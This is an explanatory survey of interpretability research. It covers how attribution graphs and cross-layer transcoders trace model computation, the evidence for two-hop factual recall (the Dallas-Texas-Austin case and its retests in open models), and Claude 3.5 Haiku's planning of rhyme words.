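An attribution graph is a diagram of how the local replacement model processes its prompt. It has a node for each active feature at each position, so a feature active at two positions has two nodes. It also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. An output node represents a next token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The open-source version of the method by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), *circuit-tracer*, includes the ten most likely tokens or as many as make up 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer.

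Each edge gives the direct effect of a source node s on a target node t. For a source feature,

edge(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two. The weight is "virtual" because no single connection in the original model has that value. If s and t are at the same position, one part of it comes from adding up the decoder vectors that s writes to the layers before t, and taking the dot product with the encoder vector of t. Other parts come from routes through attention. An attention head with a fixed pattern multiplies whatever it moves by fixed numbers, so the effect of "Dallas" on a feature several words later is still a matter of multiplication. The virtual weight sums all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature.

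The edges into a feature add up to its total input. The residual stream is a running total, and the encoder's dot product with a total equals the sum of its dot products with the parts. With attention fixed, every part traces back to some earlier feature, token or error node. So if hₜ is the input to feature t before its threshold,

hₜ = Σₛ edge(s→t)

with the sum running over all earlier nodes. *One Nonlinearity Left* compared the two sides of this equation in an eight-layer toy network, and they differed only by rounding error. In practice, software finds all the edges into a node with one backward pass, the procedure that training normally uses to work out how a result depends on everything before it.

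A small invented graph for the Dallas prompt shows the arithmetic. It has five nodes: "Dallas", "capital", "Texas", "say Austin" (a feature that promotes the token "Austin") and the output score for "Austin". It leaves out the tokens and error nodes, and sets every feature's threshold at 1. None of the numbers come from a real model.

| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight | Share of target's input |
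|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 100% |
| Texas → say Austin | 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 60% |
| capital → say Austin | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| Dallas → say Austin | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| say Austin → output | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 100% |

"Texas" receives an input of 3, which is above the threshold, so its activation is 3. "Say Austin" receives 3 from "Texas", 1 from "capital" and 1 directly from "Dallas", for a total of 5. It then adds 4 to the score for "Austin". The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is a shortcut that works in parallel with the route through "Texas".

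The table also predicts the result of an experiment. If a researcher switches off "Texas", the input to "say Austin" drops from 5 to 2. This is still above the threshold, so the feature stays active at 2 and contributes 1.6 to the output instead of 4. Together, the shortcut and "capital" still provide some support for "Austin". Whether the model would still answer "Austin" depends on the other candidates' scores.

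Thresholds can make this kind of prediction wrong. If "say Austin" had a threshold of 3, an input of 2 would switch it off and its contribution would fall to zero, even though every edge in the graph would be unchanged. *One Nonlinearity Left* found that in its toy network, threshold crossings like this caused most of the error in predictions about features two or more layers downstream.

### Influence and pruning

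Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, far too many to read, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that matter most to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues had worked backwards from a chosen feature, keeping the largest contributors at each step. That procedure can discard a node that affects the output by many routes if each of its edges is small. Ameisen and colleagues instead score every node by its combined influence along all paths.

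They first ignore the sign of each edge, then divide the edges into each node by their total so that they add up to 1. The last column of the table shows the result for the invented graph. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of every two-step path, because each entry of A² multiplies the shares along a path and adds up the paths between the same two nodes. A³ does the same for three steps. Total influence is therefore

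B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The formula follows from the fact that (I − A) multiplied by (I + A + A² + …) equals I. There is no danger of the sum growing without limit, since edges run only from earlier layers to later ones. The graph has no loops, and its paths eventually run out.

In the invented example, "Dallas" has no direct edge to the output but influences it along two paths. The path Dallas → say Austin → output has strength 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The path Dallas → Texas → say Austin → output has strength 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The entry in B for the influence of "Dallas" on the output is their sum, 0.8, of which three quarters goes through Texas. "Texas" has an influence of 0.6 on the output, and "capital" has 0.2.

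These scores measure a node's importance but not the direction of its effect. The calculation drops the signs, so a feature that strongly opposes "Austin" can score as high as one that promotes it. The scores also don't predict exactly what removing a node would do, because they divide up the inputs on this one prompt and ignore thresholds. In a graph with several output tokens, each node's score is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

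Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph in two stages. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of the total. They then keep enough of the remaining edges to account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between losing important paths and keeping more than anyone can read. For one acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55. Its completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

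The PyPI page for the open-source *circuit-tracer* software gives 80% and 98% as default settings. It also lists ready-made transcoders for Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and an open OpenAI model, so researchers outside Anthropic can build graphs without training their own transcoders.

### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many of its features are near-duplicates. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to "Digital", each in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features had positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues merged them into one supernode.

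Supernodes are also necessary because CLT features can be narrower than the concepts researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be, but each candidate was active on only some of them. A box labelled "say Austin" in a published diagram may likewise stand for several features, each with a somewhat different role.

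Researchers group features into supernodes by hand, after looking at each feature's edges and the text on which it is active. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. To draw an edge between two supernodes, they add up the source group's contributions to each feature in the target group, then take a weighted average of these sums.

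Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping process somewhat subjective. One of their groups for the basketball player Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They included it because they judged that it played the same role as the group's other features on that prompt. A researcher who expects to find a Texas step could easily assemble one from loosely related features. To reduce this risk, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. This kept them from adjusting a group to suit a result, but the groups are still interpretations.

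### Testing a graph on the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers change features in the original and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

Intervening on a CLT feature is awkward because each feature writes to many layers. Running the original model and adding the desired change at each of those layers can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. If activity at layer 2 partly causes the activity at layer 3 in the original model, a change at layer 2 will carry over to layer 3, and adding the layer-3 change as well makes the effect too large.

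Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and a new value for the feature, and calculate in advance how the MLP output of each layer in the range would change. They then clamp those outputs at the altered values, whatever else happens within the range. After the last layer of the range, the original model's MLPs compute normally. The attention patterns stay fixed throughout at their values from the unaltered run.

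A longer range includes more of what a cross-layer feature writes but leaves fewer layers that can respond to the change. A range that reached the last layer would test nothing, because the researchers would have set every MLP output themselves. In the acronym example, "Analytics" features affect the output mostly through features such as "say _A", which are in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of changing "Analytics" to shrink as the range extended past layer 13, since clamping would stop those later features from passing the change on.

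An alternative, iterative patching, lets the features inside the range change in response to the intervention. This captures knock-on effects within the range, but errors can build up as the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the activity. Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in their software and offer constrained patching as an option.

#### Why researchers use negative values

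Switching a feature off by setting it to zero often has little effect on the output, so researchers instead set it to a negative multiple of its original value. Hanna and colleagues, for example, suppressed the Texas features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, by multiplying them by −4 in layers 16 to 21.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that setting features to zero is too weak because their interventions reach only part of the mechanism. Some of the model's Texas signal may be in features that the researchers left out of the group, or in the error nodes. If the chosen features carry half the signal, setting them to zero leaves the other half in place, while setting them to the negative of their original value cancels it. The size of a group also matters. In the acronym example, the "say _A" group had one feature, compared with six in the "say D_" group. Multiplying that one feature by −1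 had only a minor effect on the output, and the researchers saw a clear effect only at −5.

In the invented graph, multiplying "Texas" by −1 changes its contribution to "say Austin" from 3 to −3. The total input becomes −1, which switches "say Austin" off, whereas setting "Texas" to zero left it active at 2.

However, JumpReLU features are never negative in normal operation, so a large negative factor adds to the risk that an intervention puts the model in an unnatural state. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors somewhat ad hoc. In the acronym tests, they also chose the range of layers that suppressed the output most for each group. The size of an effect is therefore weak evidence of how much the model normally relies on a feature. Its direction and the other features it affects are better evidence.

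#### Agreement that proves nothing

Some of the graph's predictions are bound to come true under constrained patching. Suppose that in the invented example "Texas" is in layer 8, "say Austin" is in layer 14, and the researchers patch "Texas" from layer 8 to layer 14. The clamping prevents the MLPs in between from reacting, and the attention patterns are fixed. Only the altered output of "Texas" can change the input to "say Austin", and it passes through the same decoder and encoder vectors that the researchers used to compute the edge. "Say Austin" will therefore weaken as predicted, even if the original model has no such step.

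Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if a graph contains the chain A → B → C → token, suppressing A weakens B "for free". The real test is whether the effect reaches C and the token. Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why effects beyond the patched range might not match the graph. A mechanism missing from the graph could overwhelm the predicted direct effect, or the predicted chain of effects might exist only in the replacement model, a failure of mechanistic faithfulness. A chart showing that later features rise and fall as predicted can therefore mix real evidence with effects guaranteed by the method, and a reader has to know the layers involved to tell them apart.

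For this reason Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important check. The original model's own layers after the patched range compute that output, so it can differ from what the graph predicts. Checking whether the model printed "Sacramento" also requires no interpretation, unlike deciding whether a feature really means "Texas".

Some changes in output are more informative than others. Suppressing the "say Austin" feature and seeing the probability of "Austin" fall is a weak test, because that feature acts on the output almost directly. Suppressing "Texas" is a better test because the effect has to pass through another step, but a large negative factor could also lower the probability of "Austin" by disrupting the model generally. Replacing "Texas" with another state is a stronger test still, because the graph then predicts one particular new answer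 out of the model's whole vocabulary, which general disruption would be very unlikely to produce.

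## Two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku and its retests

Lindsey and colleagues open their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the Dallas prompt. After drawing its attribution graph, they suppressed groups of features one at a time and then replaced the Texas features with those for other places. Researchers have since looked for the same circuit in open models, first on nearly the same prompt and later on a hundred similar ones.

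### The graph for the Dallas prompt

The simplified graph has two main paths. In one, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. In the other, features for "capital" activate a group called "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. Both paths lead to "say Austin", the group that promotes the token "Austin". The model needs both because the first supplies the state and the second limits the answer to a capital.

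The attribution graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which skip Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku performs genuine two-step reasoning on this prompt while also using a shortcut.

The researchers checked the graph against Haiku itself by clamping each group of features in turn to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". Some of this agreement with the graph may be automatic, because constrained patching guarantees direct effects within the patched range.

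Haiku's answers are better evidence. With "Dallas" inhibited, it named the capitals of other states. With "say a capital" inhibited, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. So the model represents the place in question separately from the kind of answer required, and damaging one leaves the other working. This is hard to reconcile with a single stored link from the whole sentence to "Austin". A stored template with a blank for the city fits more easily, because a model that had lost the city could still fill in some state's capital.

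### Replacing Texas with another place

Swapping the state features is a better test of the template idea. To find features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". Its graph had the same layout, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

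During the swap, Haiku answered Sacramento, which is wrong for Dallas and right for California, even though the prompt still contained every word that could match a memorised sentence about Dallas and Austin. It's very unlikely that any training document put Sacramento in the same state as Dallas, so completing a stored sentence wouldn't produce this answer. A template with a blank for the city doesn't explain it either, since the city was still Dallas. The California features came from a different prompt, which suggests that Haiku uses the same machinery to get from a state to its capital in both cases.

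Features that respond to text about California might also promote "Sacramento" in any context, in which case the researchers would have injected the answer instead of the intermediate step. The inhibition tests provide some evidence against this. Haiku stopped naming capitals when the researchers suppressed "say a capital", so the Texas features don't seem to produce "Austin" by themselves. A stricter test would put the same California features into a prompt that asks for something else, such as the state's governor, and check that the answer changes accordingly.

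Swaps with several other places also produced the matching capital, but some, all to places that are not US states, needed a stronger injection before the answer changed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the circuit active on the original prompt. If so, the circuit isn't a fully general procedure for finding capitals and works most easily with US states. The word "state", which remains in the prompt, may also work against an answer from anywhere else. Either way, these results are weaker because a stronger injection takes the model further from its normal activity.

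### What the shortcut and the choice of example leave open

The direct edges from "Dallas" to "say Austin" partly support the retrieval view, since they show that a learned association contributes to the answer "Austin". The swap didn't suppress the "Dallas" features, so this shortcut presumably still favoured "Austin" when the model output "Sacramento". The swap therefore shows that the route through Texas can decide the answer, but not how much that route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to inject the California features.

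Each of the two steps could still be a retrieval. At least for this prompt, though, the Dallas result rules out a model that goes from question to answer with no usable state in between.

One prompt also can't show how common two-step recall is, and a geography prompt may overstate the model's ability, since Yang and colleagues got their best results when the bridge entity was a country. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs and a biased sample, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt has also become well known, so the training data for models trained since March 2025 may include it along with an explanation of how to answer it, which makes retests with other cities more informative.

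### The same circuit in smaller open models

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported the first retest in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025). They gave Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from another company, a prompt about the same city: "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Gemma first activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and its graph also had shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. Both the two-step path and the shortcuts had appeared in Haiku.

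The replication makes it less likely that the Texas step is a peculiarity of Haiku or of the CLT that Anthropic trained for it. But it was only partly independent, because it involved some of the same researchers and the same general method. The researchers also describe an attribution graph as an "execution trace" of one example, so it can show how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how the model stores facts or answers such questions in general.

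The diagrams, which show a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, also leave out much of the graph. In a Gemma 2 2B graph of the Dallas question, human annotators grouped 21 features into five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, calculated that only 30% of the influence running from the prompt to the output passes through these features. Their own automatic method grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, which raised the share to 53%.

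*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a retest without transcoders, which might split a model's activity into tidier steps than the model really uses. The researchers instead traced circuits through the ordinary MLP neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions about state capitals in the same style. They sorted the main neurons of the "Texas" circuit into six groups, and tested groups by multiplying their activations and measuring the effect on the output. The work still involved some human judgement, since they excluded 12 neurons from the circuits by hand.

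### Does the model find the bridge entity first?

In these graphs the model finds the state and then the capital. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether models work through longer chains in such an orderly way. The view they question, which they call the hop-aligned circuits hypothesis, holds that each hop happens in its own group of layers, so a bridge entity should appear in earlier layers than anything that depends on it. They point out that most of the evidence for this hypothesis comes from two-hop questions, often built from templates.

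They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. For the main analysis, they kept only questions where the model correctly answered both the full question and every separate fact. This left 1,214 questions for Llama 3 and 408 for GPT-J, only 42 of which had four hops. They then used Patchscopes, which Biran and colleagues had used in 2024, to find the earliest layer at which they could read each entity from the model's activity.

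The table compares the average layers for the first bridge entity, read at the last word of the name the question starts from, and the final answer, read at the last word of the question.

| Hops | Llama 3, first bridge entity | Llama 3, answer | GPT-J, first bridge entity | GPT-J, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

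On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears well before the answer in both models. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appears first, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. The average order in GPT-J never reverses in this comparison.

Among the individual Llama 3 questions where both entities were readable, the answer came before the first bridge entity in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases. Liu and colleagues write that they observed no inversion on two-hop questions, which is true of the averages but hardly fits the 37% of individual cases where the order was reversed.

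#### Whether the early answer matters

An entity that is readable in an early layer may play no part in the computation. The layer may not even represent it, since Patchscopes is noisy in early layers and can produce common names, such as countries and cities, by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore discarded the outputs least similar to the question. The four-hop reversal in Llama 3 remained, though one version of this filter shrank the gap to less than a fifth of a layer.

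They also ran a causal test in which they added random noise to the starting name in the question, recorded the damaged activity, and copied it into a normal run at one position and layer at a time. The more this lowered the probability of the correct answer, the more the model depended on that activity. In GPT-J, damaging early layers at the last few words of the question had a larger effect than damaging the starting name, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama 3, damaging the last words had much less effect than damaging the starting name.

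The two pieces of evidence for this argument come from different models. Llama 3 clearly reverses the expected order on average, but its early activity at the end of the question has little effect. That activity has more effect in GPT-J, which follows the expected order on average. This weakens the case that an early answer replaces step-by-step recall, particularly in Llama 3, the more capable model.

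#### Recall and extraction

Liu and colleagues' alternative is that early layers recall many related facts at once, with varying strength, and later attention layers pick out the one that answers the question. Recall happens across layers at a single word, and also across words, as more of the question becomes available. On this account the model can reach an answer by several routes, each with its own probability. For the Dallas question, their formula would be roughly

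P(Austin) ≈ P(hop route) × P(Texas | Dallas) × P(Austin | Texas) + P(direct route) × P(Austin | direct route) + other routes

The first term is step-by-step recall. The second is what they call an intuition-like signal, in which the model gets the answer from the question as a whole, without using the bridge entity. They expect this signal to matter more in weaker models and on longer questions.

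This account can explain much of the earlier evidence. For example, Biran and colleagues corrected wrong answers by back-patching, which copies activity from later layers into earlier ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this works because it strengthens early recall of the answer. They also suggest that a model can know every fact separately and still fail because the longer question may not trigger strong enough recall of the later facts, or because the attention layers may not select the right one. But an account with many routes and adjustable strengths can fit most results, and Liu and colleagues describe their interpretation of the intuition-like signal as hypothesis-driven. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

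Their formula also fits Haiku's graph, with the path through Texas as the first term and the shortcut as the second. The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Layer-order inversion is a problem for inferring a chain from the order in which entities become readable. It matters much less for the California swap, which tests whether changing the state changes the answer, regardless of whether the state or the answer appears first. The layout of an attribution graph can't establish the order by itself either, because a CLT can flatten several hops into one.

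### A hundred capitals

Annotating one graph takes a researcher an hour or two, which is one reason the early evidence has so few examples. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, for this task, which cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph. GPT-5 mini described each feature using five passages that activated it and the tokens it promoted or suppressed, then sorted the descriptions into named supernodes.

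They applied this to 100 questions of the Dallas type in Gemma 2 2B. Fifty asked for the capital of the US state containing some city or landmark, one for each state, and fifty asked for the capital of a country. GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of the graphs. The researchers inspected the other three by hand. Two contained the relevant features, which GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and the third had none left after pruning.

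The result is strong evidence that the Dallas graph isn't unusual. The researchers pruned these graphs to their 40 to 80 most influential nodes, so in nearly every case the state or country was among the features that most influenced the output. Switching the supernode off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. Both interventions are milder than multiplying activations by a large negative number, as researchers often do.

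Doubling the supernode raised the probability of the right answer even on questions Gemma had got wrong. In those cases Gemma had identified the bridge entity but hadn't used it enough, which is the same second-hop weakness the 2024 studies found.

However, the figure of 97 is a count of labels, and GPT-5 mini may have guessed some of them. It saw the question and Gemma's three most likely answers while it sorted the features, and anyone who reads "Dallas" and "Austin" can guess that "Texas" is the missing step. GPT-5 mini was also instructed to preserve intermediate reasoning steps when it tidied its groups. It was told to take group names from the feature descriptions, which should limit the guessing but may not prevent it. For at least one question, the label is weak evidence even if it wasn't guessed. The capital of the country containing Cancún is Mexico City, so a "Mexico" feature could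 relate to the answer as easily as to the intermediate step.

More seriously, there is no comparison with prompts that mention a city but don't require its state. Gemma might activate "Texas" whenever a prompt mentions "Dallas". The suppression test shows that this activity affects the answer, but suppression is less specific than a swap.

The choice of components matters too. Patel and colleagues repeated the procedure with Gemma's raw neurons, and GPT-5 mini placed only 22% of them in supernodes, compared with 60% of transcoder features. On the question about the state containing Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a Vermont supernode. The Vermont signal may be spread over neurons that are hard to describe one at a time, or the transcoder may make the step look cleaner than it is.

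#### Swaps between fifty states

Birardi and Paulo ran swaps on a comparable scale, also in Gemma 2 2B. Their method groups features by rules instead of written descriptions. It records where each feature is most active across a handful of related prompts. A feature that repeatedly peaks on "Texas" goes into the Texas group, while one that peaks on small words just before "Austin" goes into the "say Austin" group.

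For each pair of states, they suppressed features from one state's graph and amplified features from the other's, then checked whether Gemma named the second state's capital. They let attention change in response, so their procedure constrained the outcome less in advance than Anthropic's did. As a control, they repeated this with random features matched in number and layer. They also tried three other kinds of two-hop question.

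| Question | Bridge entity | Swaps tried | Success, grouped features | Success, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | State | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | Book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | Company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | Painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

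The gap between grouped and random features is too large for general disruption to explain. Choosing the most influential features in the graph, whatever they represented, worked for only 4.2% of the state swaps. The groups therefore capture something specific about each state. Swaps to some states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, rarely worked. Birardi and Paulo think this is because Gemma gives their capitals a low probability to begin with.

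But these swaps are weaker evidence for the intermediate step than the swap in Haiku. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the pair as a success if any combination did. Some successes may come from amplifying "say Sacramento", which would change the answer whether or not the model uses California. The random features had the same number of attempts, so the comparison is fair, but the 72.8% figure doesn't show how often changing the state alone would have been enough.

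The low score for paintings is also hard to interpret. Gemma may not find the painter as a separate step, or the transcoder may represent painters badly. Birardi and Paulo say they can't tell whether such failures come from their grouping, the graphs or the transcoder.

### How often models can do it

Circuit studies examine how a model reaches an answer, usually on questions chosen because they suit the method. Accuracy tests measure how often a model can combine facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured this in open models for chains of up to six facts, with written reasoning turned off. A two-hop question in the test might be "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?"

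They built the chains from Wikidata, 200 of each length, and scored each model only on chains for which it could recall every fact separately. To reduce shortcuts, they dropped chains in which Wikidata directly linked two non-neighbouring entities or an entity's name appeared within the name of an earlier one.

DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three large open models, correctly answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions from memory. With four or more hops, none got more than 12% right, and with six hops they got between 2% and 6%.

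The models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. In this version, Detkov and colleagues gave every person and place an invented name, so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 other chains as decoys. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. Accuracy then fell, and by six hops Kimi scored 29% while the other two were at chance. These models can evidently carry an intermediate result through a forward pass. Their difficulty with two-hop questions that rely on memory comes more from retrieving facts in a form that the next step can use, as the 2024 experiments with invented facts also suggested.

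The two-hop scores of 37% to 64% are much higher than the roughly 8% that Yang and colleagues reported for the best models in 2024, but the difference is weak evidence of progress. Nearly all of Yang and colleagues' questions had a year as the bridge entity, which models find hard, and their filter for shortcuts was stricter. Two names with no link in Wikidata may still appear together in training text, so shortcuts may account for part of the higher scores. Detkov and colleagues tested only open models, so their figures may not apply to the leading closed ones.

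Good performance on one kind of two-hop question doesn't guarantee good performance on another, even when all the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models a list of connections between 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40%. Finding a point two steps away is harder than following a chain of facts, because the model has to consider several neighbours and exclude points that are also directly connected to the starting point.

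Smaller models can fail on much easier problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens of general text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of one of these other people. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from picking one of the three years at random. Changing the wording, the answer format or the architecture didn't help.

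Gemma 2 2B has a working Texas step despite having a quarter as many parameters as the birth-year models, but its task was different. It used facts from its training data, while the birth-year models had to connect new ones. Text about cities, states and capitals is also extremely common, so a model has many chances to learn that combination. Gemma's circuit is therefore compatible with a model that has learned to combine certain familiar kinds of fact but can't yet do the same with arbitrary ones.

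## March 2025: rhyme words chosen before the line is written

The Dallas prompt needs only one forward pass, because the answer is the next word. Planning involves several words, each needing its own forward pass. To look for planning, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

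The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense in the line. Lindsey and colleagues considered two ways the model could manage this. It could improvise, writing the line word by word without regard to the ending and choosing a rhyme only when it gets there. Features for the rhyme sound and for the poem's subject would then both raise the score of "rabbit" when the model chooses the last word. This risks reaching a point where no rhyming word fits. The model could instead plan, choosing a possible last word before starting the line and then writing towards it.

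Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers expected the model to improvise and set out to show that it didn't plan ahead. This is mildly reassuring, because the grouping of features is partly subjective and they weren't hoping to find a plan. But they did not formally register their predictions.

### The graph for "rabbit"

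Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Much of the important activity was on the line break after "grab it", which the model processes as a token like any other. The researchers had expected the paths for rhyme and meaning to meet at the last word.

Features active on "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". On the newline, these rhyme features activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, which promote the word itself. Other features in the full graph favour words containing the "ab" sound of "grab", so the model matches more than the final syllable.

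At the newline, the model only has to predict "His", but its forward pass already represents "rabbit", seven words ahead. This is much stronger evidence of planning than the "New York" example in GPT-J, because knowing that the next word is "His" doesn't help predict "rabbit".

A feature can be active without being part of a plan. The word "carrot" might activate "rabbit" features by association, without affecting what the model writes later. The "habit" features count against this explanation, since habits have nothing to do with carrots and "habit" fits only because of its sound.

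The features seem to be ordinary word features rather than ones reserved for planning. Lindsey and colleagues found that a similar feature for "green", taken from another poem, responds to the word in many contexts, including when it is misspelled. The feature's activity is evidence of planning only when it occurs on a line break, before the word has appeared, and affects what comes later.

A line break is a plausible place to store such information. In other graphs of Haiku, features for harmful requests were often active on the newlines after the user's message, and earlier research found that models store sentiment on commas and dates on full stops.

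### Changing the planned word

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the planned-word and rhyme-sound features at the newline, or injected different ones, and measured the probability of each possible last word. The changes strongly affected these probabilities. This is evidence of forward planning, in which an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later.

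The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each position in the text, one position at a time, and measured how likely the model was to end the line with a different word. The intervention worked only at the newline.

This result helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the "green" feature directly raises the probability of printing "green" wherever it is active. If it did, it should have had the most effect at the end of the line, just before the last word, but it had none there. The graph has separate "say rabbit" features at the end of the line, so the "green" feature presumably affects the output only after attention has carried its information forward from the newline.

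Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that an effect at a single position is not enough to show planning. An effect just before the rhyme, where he found it in small open models, would also fit improvisation.

In this test, only the injection of "green" allows a fair comparison between positions, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the newline and suppressing them elsewhere removes nothing. Constrained patching also keeps attention as it was in the unaltered run, so the test can show where the model got its last word in that run, but not whether it could have used a plan stored somewhere else. The test covers a single poem, and Jacopin notes that the paper gives neither the steering strength nor the baseline probabilities. Without these, it is hard to judge how far the intervention pushed the model from its normal state.

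Even a perfect version of this test would not show how settled the ending is at the newline. The model might identify "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes there, write the line without using that information, and then choose whichever word fits at the end. That would be a weak form of forward planning, close to the pre-caching that Wu and colleagues studied. To find out whether the planned word also shapes the line, researchers have to examine the words between the newline and the rhyme.

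### The words before the rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues therefore made a second graph, for the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features on the newline promote a group of comparison features, which are typically active before phrases such as "like a". Planning to end the line with "rabbit" thus seems to make the model favour a simile that can end with that word.

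When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit". This is evidence of backward planning, since a representation of the last word affects an earlier one. If the newline held only a list of rhymes for use at the end of the line, suppressing one of them should have left "like" unchanged.

The researchers also let the model rewrite the whole second line after each intervention, and used 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often it chose each final word. With "rabbit" suppressed, it wrote a new line that ended in "habit". With "green" injected, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but no longer rhymed. The margin of error for each probability is at most about four percentage points, but the estimates come from a single couplet and are not evidence about other poems.

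The rewritten lines are evidence of both kinds of planning. The changed last word shows that the features on the newline affect the ending, as in the earlier tests, and the changed structure shows that they also affect the words leading up to it. If the planned ending had affected only the last word, the model would have written much the same line and then added "green", whether or not it fitted.

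### Injecting words into 25 poems

To see whether this worked more widely, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words in every poem, as their published examples suggest, that is 35 successes in 50 attempts, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The lack of a baseline matters little, because a line meant to rhyme with "light" would almost never end in "rabbit" or "green" by chance.

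The examples vary in how well the rest of the line leads up to the last word. One poem opens with moonlight, and the model's original second line ended in "night". When the researchers injected "rabbit", the line became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", and when they injected "green", it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Both lines lead naturally to their last word. But in a poem about a bot named Claude, the model produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where "green" looks tacked on. That line is good evidence that the injected feature controls the last word but poor evidence that it shapes the rest of the line. The researchers selected these examples from the successes, so the examples don't show how often the rest of the line fits the injected word.

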